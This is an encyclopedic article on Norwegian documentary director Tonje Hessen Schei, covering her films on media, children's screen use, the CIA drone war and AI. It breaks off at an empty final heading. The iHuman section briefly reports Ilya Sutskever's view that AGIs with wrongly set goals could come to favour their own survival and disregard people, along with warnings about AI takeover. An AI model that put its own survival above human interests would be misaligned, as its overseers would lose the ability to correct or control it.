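# Tonje Hessen Schei: Norwegian documentary director from Play Again to iHuman

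## From media criticism to children and screens, 1996 to 2011

Tonje Hessen Schei (born 1971) is a Norwegian documentary director whose films are about technology, war and the people who control both. Her best-known films are *Drone* (2014), about the CIA's covert drone war, and *iHuman* (2019), about artificial intelligence. With *iHuman* she took the question of who controls AI to cinemas, festival debates and the United Nations. She came to that question through two earlier subjects, American television news and children's screen use.

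### Training and first work

Schei has a bachelor's degree in film production from the University of Texas at Austin, and a degree in social anthropology and a master's in film from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. These details come from UNAFF's *Independent Intervention* (2006), a United Nations Association Film Festival programme page with an unusually full list of her early work. She was researcher and co-distributor on the documentaries *All Power to the People!* (1997) and *Downwinders* (2000) for Electronic News Group, a Los Angeles company. Later biographies, such as Oslo Pix's *Tonje Hessen Schei*, date her career in independent documentary from 1996, but the UNAFF list starts with *Pathways* (1994) and *Circles* (1995).

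She also worked as a producer, director and reporter for NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. ESoDoc, a European training programme for documentary makers, dates that job to 2005–2006. In 2005 she started her own company, Ground Productions, based in both Portland, Oregon, and Oslo.

### How a Norwegian documentary gets its money

An independent documentary is made by a production company rather than a broadcaster's own staff, with money from several sources. In Norway the largest source is often the Norwegian Film Institute (NFI), the state body that gives grants to films and promotes them abroad. Regional film funds and private foundations can add to its grant, and Norwegian and foreign television channels contribute money in return for the right to show the film. The finished film usually goes first to festivals, where critics and buyers see it, and a sales agent then sells it country by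 country.

Schei said in Women and Hollywood's *Hot Docs 2015 Women Directors* (2015) that the biggest funders of *Drone* were the NFI and the Freedom of Speech Foundation, and that the broadcasters ARTE, DR and TV2 Norway also contributed. Two national awards matter for films of this kind, the Amanda for cinema and Gullruten for television.

DOK.fest München's *DRONE* (2015) lists Schei's first two features as American productions. Their market was largely the classroom. Bullfrog Films, a Pennsylvania distributor of educational films, sold them to institutions, charging $325 for a DVD of the second.

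### Independent Intervention

*Independent Intervention* (2006) is a 75-minute film about how American media covered the invasion of Iraq. Schei told the critic Joan Widdifield that it began as her master's thesis. She directed it, Ground Productions produced it, and her collaborator David Bee edited it.

She accuses the large American networks of leaving human suffering out of their war coverage and presenting the war to viewers as a success. She sets their footage beside independent reporting from Iraq, including Dahr Jamail's film of what civilians there were living through. She attributes the networks' coverage to their ownership. Widdifield, in *Movie Review*, repeats the film's figure that "5.5 corporations" own 80% of the media, then names six: Viacom, Time Warner, Disney, General Electric, News Corporation and Vivendi Universal. Widdifield's review does not define "the media" by audience,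 revenue or number of outlets, so neither the 5.5 nor the 80% means much.

Danny Schechter, a media critic whom Schei interviews, uses the term "mili-tainment" for war coverage that looks like a video game. He says networks add fast graphics and music because they are competing for viewers. Schei later returned to this comparison twice, first with teenagers who play war games and then with pilots who fight by remote control.

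Her other interviewees include Amy Goodman, Noam Chomsky, Norman Solomon and James Zogby. Bullfrog Films' list of interviewees for *Independent Intervention* includes no network executive, so viewers hear the case against the networks mostly from people who had already made it. S. Rees, reviewing the film for the magazine *Video Librarian*, found the issues important but the material familiar, and called it "an optional purchase for most" because many Iraq documentaries had already covered the same subject. Nieman Reports described a group of filmmakers who had taken up cheap digital cameras and computer editing to challenge both the war and the news coverage of it.

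According to Widdifield, Schei also argues that Americans believe what they do because they have no access to other information. This argument is weak because the film ends by directing viewers to independent reporting, much of it on the internet, where anyone with a connection could already find it. It would be more defensible to say that other accounts existed, but the largest companies decided what most people saw without looking for it.

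By the time of the film, Schei had followed the American media for twelve years and was particularly worried about corporate ownership, according to *Tonje Hessen Shei*, a biography from the Environmental Film Festival in Washington (DCEFF). Bullfrog describes the film's subject as the "systems that govern today's information flow". The phrase would fit *iHuman* well enough, with search engines and social networks in place of television networks.

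The first recorded screening was at the Longbaugh Film Festival on 8 April 2006. The date comes from a database entry, TheTVDB's *Independent Intervention* (2021). The film was then shown at human rights and peace festivals, and won a bronze audience award at Amnesty International's travelling festival in Canada.

### Play Again

With *Play Again* (2010), Schei turned from what the news leaves out to what children miss while looking at screens. Duke Gardens' *Free outdoor film* (2011), a notice for a public screening in North Carolina, gives her reason for making it. She expected that in one generation most Americans would have spent more time in the virtual world than in nature, and this distressed her.

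She follows six teenagers from behind their screens to a wilderness camp with no electricity or phone coverage. One girl sends 300 to 500 text messages a day. One boy describes gaming as "pretty much, I'd say, my life". Early in the film, Schei shows some of the young people a series of pictures. They immediately recognise the logos of Xbox, Apple, McDonald's and Target, but call the plants "flowers", "some kind of weed" and "a wishing flower". According to Duke Gardens, the average American child can name hundreds of corporate logos but fewer than ten native plants.

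The film's main screen-time figure comes from the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research body. News clips in the film, which Docuseek's *Play Again* transcribes in full, give an average of seven and a half hours of media a day for 8- to 18-year-olds. Because young people use several media at once, they take in almost eleven hours of content in that time. The film's publicity gives a wider range of five to fifteen hours a day behind screens, both for the six and for "the average American child". The top of that range is twice Kaiser's average, so at least some of the six were probably heavier users than most.

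At the camp, the teenagers put up tents, carve bows, start a fire by friction, swim in an icy river and fight a chaotic bow-and-arrow battle in the woods. Some of them clearly love it. A girl who gets a coal to glow can't wait to tell her mother, and a boy who says he feels like a wimp in most games outside his console says he now feels strong. The filmmakers also ask the teenagers to go on a "media fast", with no computer or video games, which one of them compares to being told to stab himself in the throat and stay alive.

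Between these scenes, Schei features the journalist Richard Louv, the sociologist Juliet Schor, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the neuroscientist Gary Small, the geneticist David Suzuki and several educators, who together make a four-step argument.

1. Young children learn by touching and doing, and screens take the place of that. Repeated use also strengthens particular brain circuits, until heavy users have something "very similar" to an addiction to food, drink or drugs.
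2. Screens are how advertisers reach children. Companies in the United States spent $100 million a year on marketing to them in 1983 and about $17 billion at the time of the film.
3. Children who watch more want more and buy more, and consumption drives environmental damage. One interviewee calls the link between television and climate change "direct".
4. Children who never get to know nature will not defend it. "What they will not value, they will not protect," says another.

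The third step is the weakest. Viewing has to raise desire, desire has to raise total spending, and the spending has to go on harmful things. Nobody in the film estimates how large any of these effects is, and calling the chain direct exaggerates the connection. The fourth step is easier to believe, but the camp doesn't test it because the film ends too soon to show what the six later did for the environment.

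The six teenagers in *Play Again* show that some young people who spend much of their time on screens will enjoy a week without them. They also show what screens do for them, which Schei lets them explain at length. The film can't show that screens harmed them, because the camp took away their devices but also gave them new friends, exercise and attentive adults, and, as one girl remarks, it had no mirrors. To find out which of these changes helped, Schei would have needed other groups, some at the same camp with their phones and some at home without them. The six were also not a random sample. At least two of them heard about the camp from their mothers, one of whom thought her daughter no longer went outside.

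Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to screens. One boy took to his Xbox after he moved to Portland and disliked his school, and he calls it "a coping mechanism". Another, who says gaming was destroying him from the inside, credits his recovery to friends, family and goals as well as to Trackers, the outdoor group he had joined. The evidence from the media fast is even weaker, because the teenagers reported on themselves. One says on camera that she could watch two hours of television a day and lie about it.

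To her credit, Schei includes a good deal of testimony that counts against her own case. The first speaker in the film, a teenager, argues that a tie to nature "doesn't seem essential". A strategy gamer says his hours online have made him better spoken and more organised in his thinking. One camper felt "way more alone" in the woods than at home, where he could reach about fifty people in many countries within two minutes. A boy on the media fast, asked about his screen cravings, decides that he is craving information instead.

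More recent work supports some of the adults' worries and casts doubt on others. Norway's national advice on screen use, *Skjermbruk blant barn, unge og foresatte* (2025), tells parents to keep children under two away from screens, on the grounds that the youngest develop best with adults they feel safe with. It also asks adults to limit their own use and not to soothe small children with screens. This fits the first step of the film's argument, at least for infants. But the advice is based on children's need for contact with adults rather than time in nature, and advice for under-twos is little evidence about teenagers.

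Kenneth Pettersen's doctoral research at the University of Oslo conflicts more directly with the film. Two of the educators in *Play Again* say that children play less creatively with toys tied to media, and that much of their play only imitates the screen. Pettersen spent 64 days over 18 months with a group of three- to six-year-olds, at preschool and at home, focusing on three boys who liked video games. According to the University of Oslo's *Your kids screen time may be creative*, he found that the distinction between screen time and other time often does not hold for young children, and that they brought the worlds of YouTube and Minecraft into their play. Three boys are an even smaller sample than the film's six teenagers, so the study cannot show how common such play is. But it suggests that hours of screen time are a poor measure of what a child is doing, and nearly all the figures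 in *Play Again* are counts of hours.

The film did well at environmental festivals. Bullfrog Films' *Play Again (New Edition)* lists the prize for best educational film at EkoFilm in the Czech Republic, an audience award in Portland and dozens of other festivals. The reviews on the same page are warm, but the distributor chose them. Brittany Shoot of *Bitch Magazine* still makes a useful point when she praises Schei for not making "a hysterical film about the loss of childhood". Bullfrog added a 53-minute version of the 80-minute film for teachers. The film has long been used in classrooms, and an environmental education association in Minnesota still listed it as a resource in MAEE's *Play Again* (2019).

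Sources differ over who produced *Play Again*. ESoDoc and the press materials that Women and Hollywood used list Schei as both director and producer. Bullfrog and Docuseek, whose more detailed credits are the better guide, list Meg Merrill as producer and Schei only as director. Bullfrog's page for community screenings also lists Lowan Stewart as executive producer.

*Play Again* also led Schei to her next subject. One of the six wants to become a Navy SEAL and wonders aloud whether games are the reason, since in a game taking a life is worth "one point; it's ten points". Schei told Women and Hollywood that while working on the film she came across another gamer, who had dropped out of high school, joined the military and quickly become a drone pilot. She found the step from scoring points for kills to killing real people alarming, and spoke of a "constant thinning line between the virtual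 world and war".

### Human Rights Human Wrongs

Before that film, in 2011, Schei was director of Human Rights Human Wrongs, an Oslo festival then in its third year. ESoDoc describes it as the only festival in Scandinavia to show nothing but documentaries on human rights. In the programme for Human Rights Human Wrongs (2011), she and her fellow organisers named four themes: freedom of expression, transitional justice (how a society deals with past abuses), people without protection, and conflicts over resources.

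The Oslo Documentary Cinema and the Human Rights House Oslo hosted the festival at Parkteatret from 2 to 6 February. According to Human Rights House (2011), it opened with the first Norwegian screening of *Blood in the Mobile*, in which the Danish director Frank Poulsen investigates the illegal and dangerous mining of coltan, a mineral used in mobile phones, in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

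## Drone: a film about the CIA's remote war, 2012 to 2015

Schei got the idea for *Drone* (2014) in 2010 from the gamer turned drone pilot she had come across while making *Play Again*. She said in Democracy Now!'s *Former Drone Operators Reveal Air Force Plays Key Role*, an interview from the week of the film's first broadcast, that he was training other pilots by the age of 19. She doesn't name him in her interviews, and his path may not be typical of how the military finds pilots. But his story led her to look at how closely armed forces work with the games industry, which became one strand of the film.

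The film's larger subject was the CIA. Schei told Women and Hollywood that Barack Obama had gone from promising to close Guantánamo to "simply assassinating people outside of declared war zones". She also thought Europe had kept far too quiet. In *Hot Docs 2015 Interview* (2015), she told Kurt Halfyard that people had put pressure on George W. Bush over Guantánamo and torture but asked little of Obama.

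Lars Løge produced *Drone* for Flimmer Film in Bergen, whereas *Independent Intervention* had come from Schei's own company. The Danish Film Institute lists the Danish company Radiator Film and the broadcasters ZDF/ARTE, DR and TV 2 Norway as co-producers. The Canadian documentary maker Peter Wintonick was executive producer.

### The CIA's drone programme in Pakistan

A drone strike is a missile or bomb attack from a remotely piloted aircraft. The first known American drone strike in Pakistan was on 17 June 2004. According to openDemocracy, citing *The New York Times*, it was part of a secret deal in which the CIA killed a man named Nek Mohammed and Pakistan, in return, let CIA drones into its airspace to hunt enemies of the United States. Later strikes hit the tribal areas near the Afghan border, mainly Waziristan. Because the programme was covert, the US government published neither a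 list of targets nor a count of the dead.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British reporting group, counted 421 strikes from 2004 to October 2015, which killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people (Airwars, 2015). The dead reportedly included 423 to 965 civilians and 172 to 207 children. The ranges are wide partly because outsiders could hardly get into Waziristan to check. Obama's administration carried out most of the strikes, 338 of the 389 in Ross's July 2014 tally.

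Schei's figures are looser. She told Women and Hollywood that drones had killed "thousands of civilians". That is well above the Bureau's highest figure for Pakistan, though she may have been including other countries. She told Nordisk Film & TV Fond (2015), a Nordic film fund, that only 1 to 2% of more than 3,000 people killed in Pakistan were dangerous extremists. That would be 30 to 60 people. The Bureau's figures put civilians at between 11% of the dead (its lowest civilian figure and highest total) and 39% (its highest civilian figure and lowest total). Her percentage could only be right if "dangerous" means something like a senior commander. The Bureau's lower figures are bad enough, and she could have defended them more easily.

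### Families, operators, gamers and engineers

Schei opens the film in North Waziristan, with portraits of children and old men who look into the camera. PopMatters (2015) notes that most of them are not named on screen. One who is, Zubair Ur Rehman, says that the drones look like birds and circle day and night, and that people who hear them are too frightened to work, play or go to school. In her interview with Halfyard, Schei said that doctors had met children who screamed until they threw up, and that communities had stopped holding the gatherings where they settle disputes because strikes had hit such meetings. Casualty counts don't include these harms, which is a good reason to film people who have not been hit themselves.

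Two human rights lawyers, Shahzad Akbar and Clive Stafford Smith, represent the victims and try to hold the CIA accountable for the strikes. Schei also worked with the Bureau, which had begun to identify the dead. Getting footage out of Waziristan was one of her two main difficulties.

The other was access to the US Air Force, which took hundreds of phone calls to the Pentagon and to Air Force gatekeepers. Her main inside witnesses, Brandon Bryant and Michael Haas, had already left the service. Both were sensor operators, though Schei and much of the press call them pilots. According to Airwars' *An interview with the makers of new drone documentary* (2014), a sensor operator sits beside the pilot and keeps the drone's cameras, and when necessary its targeting laser, on the target. Bryant calls himself and his colleagues "the ultimate voyeurs", and Haas says he never saw a face, only a silhouette.

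Schei paid close attention to how the operators talked. In the programme's slang, the dead were "bug splat" and people wounded by shrapnel were "squirters". She noticed that Bryant and Haas occasionally slipped and called a person on the ground "it".

For the film's strand on gaming, Schei filmed at several Scandinavian gaming conferences, where armed forces recruit players for cyberwarfare as well as drones. In the United States she looked at *America's Army*, an online game that the military made as a recruiting tool and that she said had nine million players at one point. Recruiters there also drove buses full of video games to high schools. Norway and Sweden had no armed drones, so the recruiters she met there weren't staffing anything like the CIA's campaign, but she worried that they soon would be. Farnor (2015), in *VOD film review*, uses the word "militainment", which a media critic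 in Schei's first film had applied to television news.

The comparison with video games fits the recruiting, and it fits the equipment because the military took advice from the entertainment industry on joysticks and screens. Bryant and Haas went home after their shifts and played games wearing the same kind of headset. The comparison fits the experience of killing much less well. Some operators watch a person for months, grow familiar with them, and then have to keep the drone overhead and look at what the missile did. Schei makes this point herself, and told Democracy Now! that she does not believe drone pilots think they are playing a video game. Both of her witnesses came away badly shaken, not numbed by screens.

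The film also covers the engineers who build the technology and the companies that profit from it. The American cinema chain Laemmle lists the engineers' moral stance among the film's subjects, and a speaker in the trailer calls war "an unbelievably profitable business". Schei's main concern about the technology was its spread. The film gives the number of countries with military drones as 87, and she put it at about 100 by the spring of 2015. In her interview with Women and Hollywood, however, the 100 included countries still developing one, and a military drone may carry only a camera. She expected Russia, China or Iran to begin killing people abroad with drones, as the United States had, and said it was "just a question of time". She also raised the possibility of robots that decide for themselves whom to kill, a subject she returned to in *iHuman*.

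### Who flew the strikes

The film's main disclosure is that regular Air Force personnel flew the CIA's strikes in Pakistan. Chris Woods, a British investigative reporter who appears in the film, published the finding in *The Guardian* on 14 April 2014, the day before the first broadcast. He and Schei identified the unit as the 17th Reconnaissance Squadron at Creech Air Force Base, about 45 miles from Las Vegas.

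The evidence in the film is testimony. "CIA might be the customer, but the Air Force has always flown it," Bryant says, and calls the CIA label an excuse for giving out no information. Haas, who had not spoken publicly before, says it was widely known that the CIA controlled the squadron's missions. Shortly before he left Creech, the base put up fences that hid the squadron's front doors and car park.

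Haas and Bryant both describe the squadron from outside. Haas says nobody could tell who was in there any more, and in a 2015 letter Bryant gives his own unit as the 3rd Special Operations Squadron. So they are good witnesses to what people at the base knew, but weaker ones to any particular strike. Earlier reporting makes their account easier to believe. An article republished by Global Policy Forum had already described the military supplying the aircraft and Air Force pilots occasionally flying their own missions over Pakistan. But a 2010 United Nations report quoted by Channel 4 said the CIA reportedly ran its fleet from its headquarters in Langley, Virginia. Both accounts could be true if the orders came from Langley and the crews sat in Nevada.

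The CIA, the National Security Council and the Pentagon refused to discuss the matter with Woods. The squadron's existence was not secret. A 2008 U.S. Air Force photograph shows one of its Predator drones taking off from Creech on a training flight, with no mention of the CIA.

Woods pointed out that Air Force pilots had flown U-2 spy planes for the CIA since the 1950s. Taking orders to kill from a civilian intelligence agency was new for uniformed personnel, and he could not say where the chain of command ran. The finding also complicated a reform that Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, describes in the film. He says that accountability is impossible while an intelligence agency runs the killings, and that Washington was moving its drones to the Department of Defense. If the Air Force was already flying them, the move would change who gave the orders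 and how much the public could learn, but not necessarily who flew the drones.

### The case for the strikes

Nobody from the Obama administration would give Schei an interview. The closest she came was an interview with John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser who had helped build the legal justification for using drones. She used television clips for the rest of the official case, reasoning that the media already presented it well. In one of them, the Fox News presenter Chris Wallace says that drones have killed much of al-Qaeda's leadership, cost little and require no troops on the ground. Because Schei couldn't question the people in the clips, the film presents the case for drones less strongly than the case against them.

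Officials said in 2009 that drone strikes in Pakistan had killed nine of the top 20 al-Qaeda figures, according to IPS's *US-PAKISTAN* (2009). In 2012 John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, compared the strikes to surgery that spares the healthy tissue around a tumour. Defenders can also argue that the alternatives in Waziristan, such as a ground invasion or bombing from ordinary jets, might well have killed more civilians. Counting the drones' victims doesn't settle that question, because the count has to be compared with what would have happened without the strikes.

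But the same officials refused to say how many civilians had died, and IPS's source said that even intelligence analysts in other agencies could not get the data. It is therefore hard to accept the claim of surgical precision on the government's word alone. The claim also confuses hitting the intended spot with knowing who is there. In April 2015 Obama admitted that a strike that January had killed two hostages, an American and an Italian aid worker. The missile may have landed exactly where it was meant to, but the operators did not know the hostages were in the compound. Haas's remark about silhouettes points to the same problem, as do "signature strikes", in which the CIA chose targets by their behaviour without knowing their names. Officials had told the public that these strikes had stopped, which Schei doubted.

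She also argues that the strikes create more enemies than they remove. She quotes an expert in the film who asks how anyone can win when killing four people creates ten terrorists. The mechanism is plausible, but she offers no data for the ratio, which is much harder to prove than the civilian deaths.

### Release, prizes and reviews

Arte, the Franco-German channel, showed a 58-minute version of *Drone* on 15 April 2014. A 79-minute version went to festivals, including the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA), and opened in 31 Norwegian cinemas on 27 February 2015. The film's American premiere was on 5 March at the True/False festival in Missouri. *The Guardian* put a ten-minute cut on its website, and the Danish sales agent LevelK sold the film to ten territories.

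| Date | Prize | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best Norwegian Documentary | Bergen International Film Festival |
| 2014 | Checkpoint Human Rights Award | Bergen International Film Festival |
| January 2015 | Norwegian Peace Film Award | Tromsø International Film Festival |
| February 2015 | Most Valuable Documentary of the Year | Cinema for Peace, Berlin |
| 2015 | Amnesty International Award | San Sebastián Human Rights Film Festival |
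| August 2015 | Amanda, best documentary | Norway's national film awards |
| May 2016 | Gullruten, best TV documentary | Norway's national television awards |
| June 2016 | Golden Nymph, best news documentary | Monte Carlo Television Festival |

Cineuropa's *Drone takes off at Berlin, with the peace award and foreign sales* (2015) covers the first four, and Docudays UA, a Ukrainian festival, lists the Amnesty prize. The Amanda appears in Cineuropa's *A high-octane performance for Børning as it snags four Amandas* (2015), the Gullruten in Bergens Tidende's *New price for ‘Shame’* (2016) and the Golden Nymph in VideoAge International. A separate organisation gives the Cinema for Peace prize at a gala during the Berlin film festival, though some reports treat it as a festival award. The other contenders for the prize included Laura Poitras's *Citizenfour*, which Schei named two months later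 as her favourite film by a woman.

Most reviewers admired the film and disagreed mainly about its fairness. CineVue's *Film Review* (2015) called it one of the most "well-rounded" documentaries on the war on terror. The *Los Angeles Times* critic, quoted by Telescope Film, found it solid and thought-provoking but doubted that its questions came from "the most objective of places". *NOW Toronto* thought that Schei started from the presumption that drones are a bad idea, and that by the end it was hard to disagree. Farnor gave the film eight for pertinence but only five for presentation.

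Several critics paired the film with *Good Kill*, Andrew Niccol's drama about a drone pilot. Danchev's *Bug splat* (2016) reviewed both, along with a play, a book of photographs and a work by the artist Omer Fast. Halfyard was struck by how closely the two films agree. Schei told him this was because Bryant had been a key consultant on Niccol's script. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

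### The veterans' letter

In November 2015, as *Drone* reached cinemas in New York and Toronto, Bryant and Haas went public together with two other Air Force veterans, neither of whom had spoken out before. Stephen Lewis had also been a sensor operator, and Cian Westmoreland was a technician who had helped build a station in Afghanistan that relayed drone data.

Days after the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November, the four sent an open letter to Obama, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and Brennan, who by then was director of the CIA. They wrote that they had helped kill innocent civilians and had suffered post-traumatic stress. In the passages The Journal printed, they said these deaths fed the hatred behind groups like ISIS and served as a recruitment tool, as Guantánamo had. They asked the government to reconsider its use of drones. Their service makes them strong witnesses to the killing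 and its effect on the crews, but not to its effect on recruitment, which they could not observe through a drone's camera.

They also met the press in New York, where Haas said that operators called children "fun-size terrorists" and compared killing them to cutting grass before it grows too long, according to a report that Yoder (2015) quotes. He described widespread drug and alcohol abuse, with some operators flying missions while impaired. On 20 November the four gave their first long broadcast interview together, to Democracy Now! (2015), alongside the lawyer Jesselyn Radack. They end the letter, which Common Dreams' *Former Drone Pilots to Obama* (2015) carries with its signatures, by asking Obama to consider their perspective. They feared the request was in vain, given how the government had treated Chelsea Manning, Julian Assange and Edward Snowden.

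## iHuman: a film about artificial intelligence and power, 2014 to 2021

*Drone* had raised the possibility of robots that decide for themselves whom to kill. Schei spent the next five years among people who build machines that learn, and made *iHuman* (2019), a 99-minute documentary about artificial intelligence (AI) and who controls it. The film covers weapons, but also advertising, elections, policing, Chinese surveillance and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work people can do.

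### Making the film

In Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019), her fullest interview about the film, Schei said she had spent close to five years inside the AI industry. This suggests she started around the end of 2014, when *Drone* was still screening at festivals. She filmed in the United States, Europe and China. ESoDoc also lists a TEDx talk she gave in 2016 on gaming as war.

Her early plans for the film were more optimistic about AI than the finished version. *iHUMAN*, a project page from Good Pitch, which connects documentary makers with funders, describes a film about the "pro and cons" of AI, including better health care and progress towards the UN's sustainability goals. The finished film covers these benefits in a few sentences.

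According to *iHUMAN*, a page by the sales agent Cinephil, the film's funding came from the NFI's Nye Veier ("new paths") scheme, Arts Council Norway, the European Union's Creative Europe programme, regional film bodies and several foundations, including Fritt Ord, the Freedom of Speech Foundation, which had also backed *Drone*. The broadcasters were NRK and ARTE/ZDF.

Sources differ over the film's producer, but Jonathan Borge Lie of UpNorth Film, the Oslo company that Schei co-founded, is the safest name to give. Cinephil and the Norwegian Film Institute, in *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*, name only him. The American distributor adds Mari Ellefsæter in Ro\*co Films' *iHuman*, and some film databases list about ten producers. The British Council's *iHuman* explains the longer lists, crediting Borge Lie as producer, four others as co-producers, and Sue Turley, Philippa Kowarsky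 and Annie Roney as executive producers. Kowarsky and Roney were also the contacts at the film's two international sales companies.

Between the interviews, Schei shows AI as an animated figure by the visual effects artist Theodor Groeneboom. IDFA's *iHuman* (2019) describes the figure as a shape-shifting structure that develops itself and becomes more autonomous as the film goes on. One reviewer compared it to a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*. The figure gives viewers something to look at during long discussions of data. It also suggests that AI is a single creature with a will of its own, although most of the film is about companies and governments using software for their own ends.

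### Data, prediction and manipulation

The film's argument starts with the data people leave behind. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who studies what can be learned from such data, cites an IBM estimate that each person produced 500 megabytes a day in 2012, and expects this to reach 62 gigabytes by 2025. He has worked with Facebook likes, credit card records and search histories, and says that in each case, enough data let him predict people's behaviour and uncover intimate traits.

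Whoever can do this can also choose the message most likely to sway each voter. Schei's example is Cambridge Analytica, which was hired by Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and secretly harvested data on 50 million Facebook users. In a news clip, the whistleblower Christopher Wylie says the firm profiled people to exploit their mental vulnerabilities. Ny Tid, a Norwegian magazine, calls Kosinski the man behind the firm's algorithms. Kosinski says only that the company once described its models as based on his work, and that hundreds of others use such methods.

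The film makes a good case that Cambridge Analytica took the data, but not that its targeting changed many votes. The claim that it could predict the personality of every American adult came from the firm itself, which sold persuasion and had good reason to exaggerate.

Kosinski's most disputed claim is that software can tell from a photograph whether someone is gay. He presents it as a warning, since the same methods might identify atheists or members of the opposition in countries that persecute them. Some critics compare his work to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the skull. He correctly replies that bad reasoning in the past doesn't make a claim false, but this isn't evidence that his claim is true.

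He also doesn't mention how many of the people such software flagged would be flagged wrongly. Suppose it were right about 90% of both gay and straight people, and 50 in every 1,000 people were gay. It would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 straight people, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be straight. That share would be even higher for rarer traits, such as the tendency to commit a serious crime, which Kosinski also imagines predicting. These errors wouldn't protect anyone from a government that doesn't mind making mistakes.

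Kosinski concludes that privacy is gone and that societies should prepare for life without it. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, asks in the film what the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele, who selected prisoners for death, would have done with facial recognition.

### Palantir, the police and Xinjiang

Schei then moves from companies that want data for business to police forces and armies that want it for security. Palantir, an American data analysis firm, got one of its first investments from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel advised Trump's transition team. A speaker in the film says that Palantir combines records of where people live, work and travel and whom they know, so that the police, immigration officers and intelligence agencies can find them. Trump had promised to deport millions of immigrants, which the speaker considers impossible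 without this kind of intelligence.

The film's clearest explanation is of predictive policing. American police stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and an algorithm trained on the resulting records sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests that are added to the data. If two districts had equal crime but one had twice the patrols, the police would probably record more crime in that one, and the software would predict more crime there. The film doesn't measure how large this effect has been in any city, but it can happen with existing technology and without bad intentions.

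Schei's strongest evidence of harm from a government's use of AI comes from Xinjiang, in north-western China. A human rights researcher describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system that produces lists of people to send to political re-education. People her team interviewed described a region full of cameras, checkpoints, body scanners and QR codes outside homes. According to the film, 13 million Turkic Muslims live under this surveillance.

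### From Project Maven to autonomous weapons

The section on weapons closely follows on from *Drone*. Lee Fang, a reporter for the investigative website *The Intercept*, describes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to military video. A speaker giving the Pentagon's view says that one sensor could film an entire city, but that three teams of seven people could get through only 15% of the footage. Google secretly agreed to train software to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan. The software would do some of the watching previously done by sensor operators like Brandon Bryant.

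Google told its staff that the work was worth at most $9 million. Internal emails that Fang obtained show the company expected as much as $250 million and a certification that would let it compete for contracts worth up to $10 billion. Some employees resigned and others signed a petition.

Maven was software for finding targets, and people still decided whether to fire. The film then turns to weapons that fire without a human decision, and a speaker warns that with the hardware in place, someone would only have to flip a switch. The warning is plausible, but Maven wasn't such a weapon. The Pentagon speaker says the United States doesn't want AI to choose whom to attack, then adds that authoritarian rivals will have fewer scruples. That gives the United States an obvious reason to change its position, and the film would have been better if someone had pressed him on it.

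### A handful of companies

Near the start of the film, a speaker says that a few people at a few technology companies "steer what a billion people are thinking today", according to the transcript in Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)*. In *Independent Intervention*, Schei had blamed the concentrated ownership of television networks for what Americans knew about Iraq. In *iHuman* she describes a more detailed mechanism. Google and Facebook sell advertising and need people's attention to do it, so their software recommends more of whatever people already liked. Users then hear mainly from their own side, and politics becomes more extreme.

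One speaker says that algorithms have "partially" pushed polarisation around the world. Business Doc Europe attributes a version of this line to Kosinski but omits "partially", which makes the claim stronger. Schei illustrates the point with Jair Bolsonaro's election in Brazil, but Brazilians had many other reasons to be angry in 2018, and the film cannot separate their effect from Facebook's.

Jack Poulson, a researcher who resigned from Google, gives more specific testimony about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was planning for China that would block searches about human rights and student protests. When he raised the matter, managers and colleagues said they knew nothing, and a meeting about it did not address his concerns.

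### AGI: the builders and the critics

The film gives two men who build AI the most time to talk about its future. Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist of OpenAI, an American AI company, and Schei featured him again in a short film in 2023. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose group in Munich and Switzerland developed LSTM, a type of neural network later used in phones for speech recognition. Festival publicity calls him "the father of AI", though AI research began before he was born.

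Sutskever expects computers for neural networks to become perhaps 100,000 times faster within a few years. He says the first AGIs will be enormous data centres that use as much energy as 10 million homes and leave people with almost no economically useful work. He also says they will have goals of their own, and if their makers get those goals wrong, natural selection will favour the systems that put their own survival first. Such systems needn't hate people to disregard their interests, he argues, just as people like animals but don't ask their permission before building a motorway.

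The selection argument depends on there being many AGIs that copy themselves and compete, and Sutskever doesn't explain why the world would allow that. His more practical worry, that developers in a race will have less time to make their systems safe, holds even without this argument. He therefore wants several countries to build AGI together. He also admits that many experts are unsure when AGI will come, or whether it will come at all, but none of them explains these doubts in the film.

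Schmidhuber is much calmer. As a boy he decided to build something that would learn to be smarter than he was, so that he could retire. He thinks a clever machine must be free to invent its own tasks, and accepts that this makes it hard to predict. When asked whether he feels responsible, he says he is no more responsible than Einstein's parents were for Einstein. But Schmidhuber expects his machines to transform the universe, and Einstein's parents had no such aim for their son.

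The critics worry about different things. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says in the opening that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Ny Tid recalls that five years earlier, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also appears in the film, had warned in an article with Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek against dismissing an AI takeover as mere science fiction. Philip Alston and Ben Wizner are human rights lawyers, and the film's legal argument is about power that people already hold. One speaker describes a "surveillance time machine" that would let a government look back through years of anyone's movements. Sutskever builds AI himself, but his view of the danger is closer to Tegmark's than to Schmidhuber's.

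Schmidhuber also says that regulation won't work, because scientists are too curious to obey it and no army will risk falling behind. Ny Tid complains that Schei lets such claims go unchallenged and that they can be self-fulfilling. Her own footage offered a good reply, since if the first AGIs need as much energy as 10 million homes, only a few organisations can build them and inspectors could easily find the buildings. Rivalry between armies is a harder problem, but states have agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons despite it.

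The film ends with calls for international governance, human rights protections and a ban on turning AI into a weapon. By late 2026, no binding agreement of this kind covered all the leading AI powers. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, but it does not commit them to specific rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it applies only to the EU market and excludes military uses.

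### What Schei thinks

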